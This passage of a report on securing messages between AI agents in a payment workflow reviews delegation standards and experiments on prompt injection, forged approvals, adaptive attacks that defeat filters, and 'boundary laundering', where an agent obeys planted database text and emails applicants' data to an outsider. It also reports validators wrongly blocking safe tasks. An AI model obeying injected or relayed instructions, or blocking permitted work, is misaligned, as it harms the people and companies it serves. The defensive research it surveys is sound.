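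A2A does much less about authority. It leaves the server's developer to decide what a caller may do once the server knows who is calling. Version 1.0 did add a way for an agent to pause a task and ask for authorisation. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can also pause and pass the request back, until the request reaches somebody who can decide. The payment agent could use this to ask the finance manager about a new bank account.

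However, AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what the manager's answer would permit, how long that permission would last or how to withdraw it. The specification does warn that permission for one step doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. Ghumare adds that any login details the agent needs should go to it directly, because every agent in the chain could read them if they were passed along it.

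An A2A message also has no standard field for the operation the sender wants. The receiving agent infers it from the text, so a program that enforces a $20,000 limit has no amount to check unless the company adds its own fields. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a compromised agent could gain new ones by declaring them.

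AGNTCY's current software can control which tools an agent may use, and it can ask a person to approve a call by phone notification. This gives the payment agent permission to use the payment tool in general, rather than to pay one invoice. AGNTCY has published an example of a token that names the person, the agents, the task and the permitted action, but its software doesn't issue such tokens yet.

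### What AP2's mandates record

AP2 covers one kind of authority, permission to buy something, in more detail. It records that permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what a buyer has agreed to.

The original version of Google's AP2, from September 2025, had three kinds of mandate. Vellum's *Google's AP2* explains that the user signed an intent mandate for a purchase the agent would make later, with limits on things like price and timing. The cart mandate recorded the exact items and price. The merchant signed it first and then the user did, so neither could later claim that the order had been different (BlockEden.xyz, 2025). The payment mandate showed the bank or card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the user had been present.

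AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has only two kinds of mandate, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it approves one exact purchase. The open mandates serve roughly the same purpose as the old intent mandate.

Suppose the manufacturer buys its pumps through AP2 and lets an agent place the order:

1. An employee signs open mandates for up to 23 pumps at no more than $800 each, on a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
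2. The supplier signs a checkout for 23 pumps at $18,400.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout and attaches the open ones.
4. The supplier compares the order with the employee's limits, and the credential provider, which supplies the payment details, does the same for the payment.
5. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the agent ordered 24 pumps, the supplier's software should refuse the order. Ordinary code has to make these comparisons, even if a model handles the rest of the supplier's communication. A dishonest supplier would have little reason to refuse an oversized order, so the buyer depends more on the credential provider, which checks the payment but not the contents of the order.

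AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. The rule is meant to stop one approval from being used to pay for several orders. But it depends on the agent obeying it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the companies that check mandates should keep their own record of the ones they have accepted.

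Version 0.2's biggest limitation for the invoice chain is that it doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate to another. It could record that an employee allowed a purchase and that a particular agent made it, but the handoff between the procurement agent and the payment agent would need some other record.

### Three ways to record who authorised what

South and colleagues' scheme starts with a person authorising an agent. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that also records each later handoff. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) focuses on what an investigator would need after something went wrong.

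| Scheme | Who signs | What the signatures cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A login provider vouches for the user and agent; the user signs the delegation | The user, the agent, the limits and the expiry date | How to turn limits in plain language into exact rules |
| Dalugoda (HDP) | The organisation that issues the token | The person, the stated purpose and every recorded handoff | Whether an action fits the purpose, and which agent really made each entry |
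| Liu and Yu | The company that runs each agent; both companies sign when work passes between them | The exact output and the link to the previous agent | Whether the output is true, safe or permitted |

In South and colleagues' scheme, the user's delegation token refers to two other tokens, one that identifies the user and one that identifies the agent. A thief therefore can't attach the user's permission to a different agent. The delegation token also has an expiry date or can be cancelled.

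Deciding what to write in it is harder. A manager might want to allow "the usual supplier bills", but software can't enforce "usual". South and colleagues think plain language is too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest having a model turn it into exact rules for the manager to review and ordinary software to enforce. They leave testing this translation to future work, and the model could easily get it wrong. If the manager meant $20,000 a week and the model wrote $20,000 per payment, a busy manager might sign it anyway.

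Dalugoda's HDP, short for Human Delegation Provenance, adds an entry to the token at each handoff. The original signature covers the person, the purpose and the limits. Each agent's entry has its own signature, which covers the original signature, all earlier entries and the entry itself. If anyone changes the procurement agent's entry, its signature and all later ones fail verification. But an attacker can delete the last entry and the shorter chain still passes verification, because no later signature covers the deleted entry.

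Anyone with the issuer's public key can check an HDP token without contacting a server. The check also covers whether the token has expired, which happens after 24 hours by default, and whether it belongs to the current session. A stolen token could therefore still work within the same session until it expires.

The first version uses the issuer's key for every signature, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a handoff but not that a particular agent made it. If the agents share that key, one compromised agent can forge the whole chain, including the manager's authorisation. Otherwise, they have to contact the issuer each time they add an entry and lose some of the benefit of working offline. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

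HDP also doesn't enforce the limits it records. If a prompt injection misleads the procurement agent, the agent can add an entry with a false summary, such as "matched invoice", and every signature will still be valid. Dalugoda acknowledges this and presents HDP as a tool for accountability, not a complete defence. Its clearest benefit is that an agent's action without a valid token would stand out in an audit.

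Liu and Yu assume that the model may be compromised, so the software that runs the agent signs a hash of each output as it leaves. An investigator can then confirm exactly what the agent sent. A prompt injection can still change the output before the software signs it, in which case the signature correctly shows that the agent sent a bad message.

They mainly compare how two designs handle a stolen key. Suppose the supplier has an agent too, and a criminal steals the key that signs its records. If only the receiving side signs a handoff, the criminal can forge a record showing that the manufacturer delegated work to the supplier's agent. If both companies must sign, the forgery fails because the criminal doesn't have the manufacturer's key. However, requiring both signatures means the handoff stops whenever the manufacturer's signing service is offline.

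This protection wouldn't help much inside the pump company. When one company runs both agents, Liu and Yu's design requires only that company's signature, so anyone who steals its key can rewrite the later part of the chain. They recommend the double signature for handoffs between companies and a simpler linked record for handoffs within a company.

Liu and Yu tested their software on 27,000 deliberately invalid records, and it accepted none. They describe this as a test of whether they had programmed the rules correctly, which is fair, since they chose the kinds of alteration themselves. In a small live test with A2A, MCP and a local model, 30 tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with double signatures and 771 without any records. The simpler linked record took 826 milliseconds, so these differences are partly noise. Still, the results suggest that signing needn't slow agents down much.

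### If an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi suggest that the whole system should ensure an agent can do only what somebody explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker completely controls the agent's model.

They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. To deal with these, they say a system must meet eight requirements:

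- It can trace every grant back to a person.
- Each handoff can only narrow authority.
- Tokens work only for their holders.
- Tokens expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Withdrawing a permission takes effect promptly everywhere.
- A tamper-evident log records every sensitive action.
- Software outside the model decides what to allow.

The last one matters most, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any permission decision that the model makes.

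By default, the common frameworks CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph met none of the eight requirements. MCP's authorisation rules met one and partly met several others. For example, MCP ties each token to a particular server, so a token for the purchase-order database wouldn't work on the payment server. But it doesn't require each handoff to narrow the authority passed on.

The evidence for these ratings varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, read the relevant code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so the result is better read as a warning to developers than as a list of bugs. Two of the paper's tables also rate MCP differently. One gives it partial credit for changing keys and withdrawing permissions but none for logging, while the other gives it partial credit for logging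 but none for changing keys or withdrawing permissions.

Dantuluri and Sundi also rate nine existing standards and building blocks, none of which meets all eight requirements. They stress that nobody has combined these properly for agents. Their ratings suggest that combining them wouldn't be enough, because none of the nine fully covers withdrawing permissions or keeping a complete log, so developers would have to build those parts themselves.

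Developers may not be using the available standards well. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without requiring a login. The same researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard way to give one service limited access to another, and found at least one login flaw in every one.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a bearer token. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

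The 8,100 figure is the size of the simulated system, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The more important result is that the sub-agent's reach stayed the same size as its task. The forged tokens are weak evidence, since random guesses almost never produce a valid signature. The tests didn't include a live model, and the researchers haven't released the broker. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same ideas.

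Like the registry that Cai and colleagues proposed, the broker only keeps an agent within its task, so it does not reliably block the confused deputy. It would refuse a payment to a fraudster's account only if the grant specified the correct account.

### Which standards are ready?

The April 2026 review *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace authority back to a person. It attributes much of the problem to OAuth, which assumes that a person is there to give consent and that access passes only once, from a user's application to a service. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let agents reuse the person's own token or give them broad, permanent keys, and neither approach leaves a clear record of who delegated what.

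The IETF has had a finished standard since 2020 for exchanging one token for another, which can record that one party acts for another. Its work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage, and much of it consists of Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anybody can submit. According to the IETF's page for *A2A Requirements in Enterprise* (Zhang, 2025), a draft is valid for at most six months and shouldn't be cited as a settled reference. Zhang's draft proposes stricter A2A requirements for companies and had an expiry date of 1 June 2026.

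HDP is also an individual draft, so its presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. It was active in March 2026 and would have expired by the end of September unless Dalugoda renewed it.

Some drafts already influence real systems. One lets an agent identify itself with a web address where it publishes its public key, so a company doesn't have to register every partner's agent in advance. MCP's July 2026 version recommends this method when the two sides have no earlier registration, even though the method was still a draft in August. Other drafts cover how to carry a record of earlier calls within one organisation and how to share authorisation details between organisations.

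The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that South and colleagues build on, published a white paper on agent identity in 2025. According to Dalugoda, the paper treats delegation between agents as a priority and finds that current protocols work poorly for agents that create sub-agents or act for several people at once. OIDC-A has a similar name to the foundation's standard but is a separate research proposal.

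*Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that a system check each request, even one from inside the company's network. The guide came out before companies had agents like these, and it doesn't define a delegation chain for them.

Work on agent payments has moved to another group, the FIDO Alliance, best known for phishing-resistant sign-in methods. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated AP2 to the alliance on 28 April. According to the alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a group on how people delegate actions to agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair another on payments. The payments group is working from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how a buyer gives consent,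 while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that others can check.

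## Which defences work at the handoff?

The standards in progress would help the payment agent check who authorised a message, but the results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether that stops attacks. In one, signing messages cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, while in the other, signed approvals made no difference. Most of the difference in results is because the researchers gave their attackers different powers.

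### Fourteen routes into six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy built a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator gives work to five other agents, which retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. The attacker can plant text in something an agent reads, such as a filing or a database record, but doesn't control any of the agents.

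The researchers wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They tested every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, but reported only the highest success rate for each route. Each result therefore describes the most vulnerable of the three models on that route. All three models date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better against the same attacks.

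Every agent had written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests, but four of the six still broke their limits at least once. Attacks in tool results succeeded most often, at 43% of the time, compared with 31% for attacks in messages between agents, 28% for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, and 19% for attacks typed in by a user.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

- Each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Receiving agents set aside anything unsigned.
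- Software at each agent's boundary checks a message's structure and length, and a small classifier looks for instructions in what should be data.
- A gateway outside the model lets each agent use only the tools its role requires.
- A monitor compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

| Defence | Typed by a user | Tool results | Between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
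|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Overall, the four defences cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. (The table's bottom row averages about 3.2% over the 14 routes, which doesn't quite match the paper's total.) Each defence helped mainly with one or two kinds of attack. Signing did nothing against attacks that arrive through tool results, which is how a fraudster's invoice would reach the email agent. Limiting tools stopped agents from using tools outside their roles, but a deceived agent could still misuse the ones it had.

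Some results are hard to explain. Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth floods an agent with so much text that its instructions no longer fit in its context window, and it succeeded 28% of the time without defences. If signing had no effect on this attack, the average for the four would be at least 7%, but the table gives 2.8%. The boundary checks limit message length, which should help against flooding, but the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%.

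Signing adds 3 milliseconds to each message and the boundary checks add another 12, so a job with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds longer. That is 4.7% of its usual 4.8 seconds, which a supplier wouldn't notice. The classifier's false alarms could be more of a nuisance, since it wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content.

### A reviewer that approves everything

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once an attacker controls an agent. In their system, a supervisor sends each task to a researcher that gathers information, then to a validator that reviews the request, and finally to an executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, each with three random seeds.

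The first attack replaced the validator with a program that held the key for signing approvals and was built to approve everything. The relevant result is therefore how many of the unsafe tasks the executor carried out, which was all of them without protection and none with two protections in place.

One protection was a signed token that tied each approval to a particular task and worked only once. The other was an independent policy check, which compares each proposed action with fixed rules before it happens. Like Louck's PCAT, the check works outside the model. The token alone was no better than no protection, because the attacker could sign valid tokens. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. The comparison used only one seed, but the mechanism is simple enough that more runs would be unlikely to change the result.

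The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the main policy used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it already contained the right answers. The researchers also wrote a separate list of which actions could affect which records, without using the labels. That list blocked every unsafe action too, but the same team had written the tasks. The experiment shows that software can enforce good rules against a compromised reviewer, but a company would still have to write good rules for its own payments.

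### When a signature helps

A signature check would reject messages forged by Paul and Nandy's attacker, who could plant text but had no signing key. Safin and colleagues' attacker had the key, so every forgery passed the check. They point out that a signature authenticates a message's origin but doesn't establish that the requested action is permitted.

The most likely attacker in the invoice chain has no key and doesn't need one, because an email agent that accepts the fake bank notice as real will pass on the false number with a genuine signature. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a lying agent that uses its own key as one that "signs its own lie", but the email agent signs the false number without detecting that it is false.

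| What the attacker can do | Does checking signatures help? | Does an independent policy check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Send messages in an agent's name, without its key | Yes, the forgery fails | Yes, if the action breaks a rule |
| Deceive an agent with planted text | No, the agent signs the result | Yes, if the action breaks a rule |
| Sign with a stolen key | No, the forgery passes | Yes, if the action breaks a rule |

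This makes the 2.8% harder to interpret. In some of Paul and Nandy's attacks between agents, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which would normally carry a valid signature. The record of contributors may have exposed these attacks, or the test messages may not have had genuine signatures, but it isn't clear from the paper which. It's safest to treat the result as evidence that signatures stop forged messages, and not to expect the same protection when an agent has been deceived.

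Ghosh's alternative, Proof-Carrying Messages, requires evidence from a source other than the sender. A separate service records tool calls and human approvals in a log that the agent can't edit. When the agent makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records, and the receiver's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the email agent claimed that the supplier had confirmed its new account, the software wouldn't mark the claim as proven on the agent's word alone.

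In a test with 712 false messages, this method accepted 10, while plain A2A accepted all of them. Ghosh designed both the method and the test, and A2A was never meant to check whether messages are true, so the comparison favours the new method. In each of the 10 failures, the sender cited real evidence that was out of date, such as a software test that passed before somebody changed the code. A record of a phone call to the supplier in March would have the same weakness if the supplier changed banks in May.

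### Filters and blocked work

In Safin and colleagues' second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery also made it block 49% of the safe ones. The policy check didn't cause this, since it acts only after the validator approves a task. With both protections switched off, the validator blocked 59% of the safe tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

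The next test added a filter between the researcher agent and the validator. The filter was another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that somebody had already reviewed or approved the task. The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The validator also began approving about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all of them.

The filter removed 97% of the forged approvals in this experiment, but the forgeries were blatant, and Safin and colleagues warn that it might do much worse against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences target prompt injection, while others try to stop users from getting harmful answers. For most of them,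 the attack success rate was originally reported as near zero, but it rose above 90% once attackers could adjust their text to each defence.

Two of these defences make the trusted instructions more prominent, by marking them or by repeating them after the untrusted text. The success rate of fixed attacks against these defences was as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Filters that look for injected text can also fail against adaptive attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 94% of the time against the detection filter PromptGuard, compared with 100% when there was no defence.

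These results cast doubt on Paul and Nandy's figures too. They revised their attacks to get past the agents' written instructions, but then used a fixed set to test the four defences. The 9.5% for boundary checks is probably the most optimistic figure in their table, because those checks rely partly on a classifier that an attacker could learn to avoid. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better.

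Models have become harder to fool since then, but attackers also have better models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for text that would make a target model use an unrelated tool. The groups had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in only one.

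The number of attempts and the attacker's ability both mattered. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios. When older Gemini models ran the attack, it resisted in nearly all scenarios. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model, and the tool calls they tried to trigger were mostly harmless, so a model might resist more often when the attack involves sending money. A fraudster who emails a company usually can't see how its agent responds. These percentages therefore don't predict how often a single fraudulent invoice would succeed, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on its model alone.

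*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code does this well because the text it must look for can be specified exactly. It can compare an account number with a supplier file just as reliably, but it can't tell whether a letter from a supplier is honest.

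### Forbidding dangerous combinations

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that are each allowed. For example, a company might let an agent read confidential documents and send email to outsiders, but not want it to do both in the same job. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes software that records each session's history outside the model and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The software also narrows authority at each handoff, much as a delegation chain does, and compares each action with the job's declared purpose.

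Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work after its first legitimate step, so the results didn't depend on whether an attack would trick a particular model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack in office work, banking, travel and messaging, the software stopped every attempt to send data or money to the attacker. Without it, 75% to 100% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the setting. The software also cut the success rate of attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of other unwanted changes, such as fake calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

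This protection depends heavily on how complete the list of forbidden combinations is. In another test, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair let about 40% succeed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such defences, notes that the guarantee also requires the software to check actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each carry out half of a forbidden combination at the same moment, just as two copies of a payment program can both find the same invoice unpaid and pay it twice.

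Agents also completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of their legitimate tasks, or 8.6 points fewer if a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. Under the stricter setting, the drop was largest in banking, from 69% to 50%. That's a large drop for a finance department, although a company could probably reduce it by writing rules for its own routine payments.

Muruaga acknowledges that the software doesn't check whether the details of a permitted action are right. Of 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. A changed account number would get through for the same reason, and would also get through the registry that Cai and colleagues proposed.

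The company could enforce separation of duties in software by forbidding the combination of changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. But the history covers only one session, and Muruaga found that attacks split between sessions succeed. The fake bank notice arrived a week before the invoice, so the change and the payment would probably happen in different sessions.

### Separating instructions from data

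CaMeL, a 2025 design, tries to keep agents from following instructions in untrusted text. It uses two models, as Willison had proposed in 2023. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and can apply rules before any tool call. Because the planning model never reads the untrusted material, nothing written there can add a step to the plan.

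*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. But that test uses single agents, and protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a chain of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants.

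The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the database's contents as data and kept to their plans. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model treated the whole request, including the attacker's part, as a trusted instruction. The agent added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent worked as designed, but the handoff turned data into an instruction. The researchers call this boundary laundering. It closely resembles the way a summary can drop the word "unverified".

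The problem is provably general, at least for systems where agents call other agents as tools. If such a system has two or more agents and any source of untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass results along, some legitimate request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

A defence called multi-CaMeL divides each handoff into two parts. One contains instructions, and software keeps out anything derived from a tool result. The other contains values that the receiving agent can use but its planning model can't read. At the pump company, the payment agent might receive an instruction to pay the matched invoice, with the amount and account number sent separately as values.

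| Protection | Average attack success rate, five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The average without protection combines results ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. The attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist adaptive ones. Multi-CaMeL should hold up better than a filter because an attacker's text can't make ordinary software move a value into the instruction part. But the current software sometimes loses track of a value's source when the value depends only indirectly on untrusted data, so the separation could still fail.

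CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes agents less flexible. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using it on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when the data made one necessary. Paying invoices follows much the same steps each time, so it may suit this design better than maintenance.

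Multi-CaMeL alone wouldn't prevent the $18,400 loss, because it would pass the false account number along as a value, as designed. CaMeL can also enforce rules about which values a tool may use, but the researchers left those rules out of their tests.

### Where the account number came from

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a defence in which every value carries a record of its sources and a level of trust, and software checks each value separately before a tool can use it. If an agent combines two values, the result gets the lower level of trust, and passing a value along never raises its level. A company could use this to let its payment tool take the amount from an invoice but take the account number only from the trusted supplier file.

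The software has to trace where the value came from, because the same number could appear in several places. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a method that follows a value back through each fact used to produce it. An agent then can't justify a payment just by showing that the account number appears somewhere in the text it has read.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a weaker check, which trusted any payee who had already appeared in a recipient or sender field. One planted line defeated it for 94% to 99% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter rule accepted a payee only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent itself had made. That worked against the attacks in the test, but it wouldn't help if somebody had tampered with the directory, or if staff had entered the scammers' account number themselves,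 as Studco's did.

Using a model to judge the difficult cases doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains a new account number. A model compares the payment with the user's request and looks for signs of an attack, such as commands that don't belong in a bill. According to the paper, this check won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

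Tracking sources can also block too much. When an agent reads something with a restricted label, software that can't tell which parts influenced the agent has to put the same label on everything the agent produces afterwards. The label then spreads to other agents, and more of their actions become forbidden. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in more than 9,000 tasks, without using language models.

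Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because the material passed through fewer intermediaries. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. So did dividing the tools among more agents, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

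At the pump company, the email agent reads strangers' mail all day, so under a strict rule nearly everything it wrote would count as untrusted. The company could never pay a supplier that had really changed banks unless someone could approve the new account number. The accountants' call-back could provide that approval, with the number going into the supplier file only after an employee has confirmed it.

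## What rules should govern messages between agents?

Requiring a phone call before any change to the supplier file protects the pump company from a false account number. It does less against an outsider who poses as one of the company's agents, or an agent that asks for more than anyone approved. A company needs a few rules to cover all three threats, and published guidance provides some of them.

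The best-known guidance comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. In December 2025, it released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of ten major risks for AI agents. The paper credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. The seventh risk is insecure communication between agents, which lets an attacker forge, alter or replay their messages. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept the fake and send it their messages.

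Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* applies OWASP's nine guidelines for this risk to an imaginary group of health agents. Agents should encrypt their messages and prove their identities to each other. They should sign messages and check them for hidden or altered instructions, use nonces and timestamps to prevent replay, and refuse older, weaker versions of a protocol. OWASP also suggests padding messages to a standard size so that an eavesdropper can't guess much from their length, a precaution that probably matters more for medical records than for invoices.

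These guidelines mostly protect messages from outsiders. Velida notes that a compromised agent can send a false message with a valid signature, and suggests checking that each reply has the expected type and a plausible size. But a false account number would pass both checks, because it looks just like a real one. OWASP's ninth risk, people trusting agents too much, is closer to the invoice problem. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment.

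### Eight rules

The rules below combine OWASP's advice with accounting controls and the experiments on defences. The last column separates published advice from inference.

| Rule | What it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate every sender | An outsider poses as one of the company's agents | Published (OWASP) |
| Treat another agent's message as information, not permission | One deceived agent gives orders to the rest | Published (Antipov) |
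| Carry the original human grant, and narrow it at each handoff | An agent asks for more than anybody approved | Published (Dantuluri and Sundi) |
| Send verification status as a data field | A summary drops the word "unverified" | Published (Hu); letting only a recorded phone call set the field is an inference |
| Take bank details from the supplier file, never from a message | A false number in an invoice or summary redirects the money | Accounting practice; applying it to agents is an inference |
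| Confirm a change of payee through a separate channel | An impostor changes the supplier file | Accounting practice; applying it to agents is an inference |
| Let no agent both create a payee and release money | One deceived agent carries out the whole fraud | Accounting practice; treating agents with a shared login as one agent is an inference |
| Keep a record that lets the company trace a payment and revoke an agent's access | The company can't find the mistake or stop the next one | Published (OWASP; Dantuluri and Sundi) |

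### Rules about who is asking

Requiring agents to authenticate their messages is the rule with the strongest evidence, at least against outsiders. In Paul and Nandy's tests, signatures stopped most of the attacks between agents and added little delay, though somebody has to issue, protect and replace the keys. Signatures don't stop an agent from passing on a false message that it has accepted as true.

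A signature can also give a model a bad reason to believe a claim. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an agent chose between two software packages after one publisher had falsely written that the other package was no longer being developed. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 trials. With a valid signature attached, it did so in 69, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. It would probably be safer for ordinary software to check signatures without showing the model the result.

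The next rule is that a message from another agent can provide information but not permission. When the procurement agent asks for a payment, the payment agent learns that an invoice may be due, but it still needs permission from somewhere else. The agents that ran malware for another agent are good evidence that companies need this rule. Writing it into a model's instructions may not be enough. Louck and colleagues labelled each package description as a statement by the package's own publisher, but the attack still worked in all 72 trials because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway. Their strongest form of labelling cut the attack's success rate to 4.2%, but it disrupted more honest choices than deleting the false sentence did.

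Software therefore has to enforce the rule by refusing any payment without a grant. The drawback is that one agent can no longer simply tell another what to do. False information can still mislead an agent that has permission.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has standing, the right to make claims about a subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not a rival's, and software can check this without knowing whose claim is true. When they used the check to decide which entries to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices.

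A company could extend this idea to its own agents. The procurement agent would have the authority to report that an order matches, but not to supply a bank account. This is an inference from an experiment on software packages, not payments. The rule wouldn't expose the fake bank notice, since a supplier has the authority to announce its own new account, so the company would still have to find out whether the supplier sent the notice.

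A grant that starts with a named person and narrows at each handoff limits how much a deceived agent can spend. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, also calls for human authorisation with limits that others can verify in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Dantuluri and Sundi tested narrowing grants without a live model, so it isn't clear how often the limits would block a company's real work. A manager has to define those limits precisely enough for software to enforce, and sign a new grant for anything unexpected. Even then, the payment agent could send an approved amount to the wrong account.

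### Rules about the money

Hu's experiments are good evidence that verification status matters, but they didn't test sending it as a data field. Adding the field takes some programming, and its value can be wrong. It is probably safest to have an employee's recorded phone call set the field and to prevent any agent from changing it.

A rule that account numbers can come only from the supplier file needs less evidence to justify it, because a number that the payment software never reads can't redirect money. The rule mainly delays new suppliers, who have to wait until somebody creates a record for them. Any change to the file still needs a call-back, which has no measured success rate and fails if somebody skips it.

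The company could separate duties with software like Muruaga's, but that works only within one session. It would therefore be safer to have a rule that an agent that releases money can never create or edit a payee. This rule adds at least one handoff, and it doesn't help if both agents rely on the same false claim.

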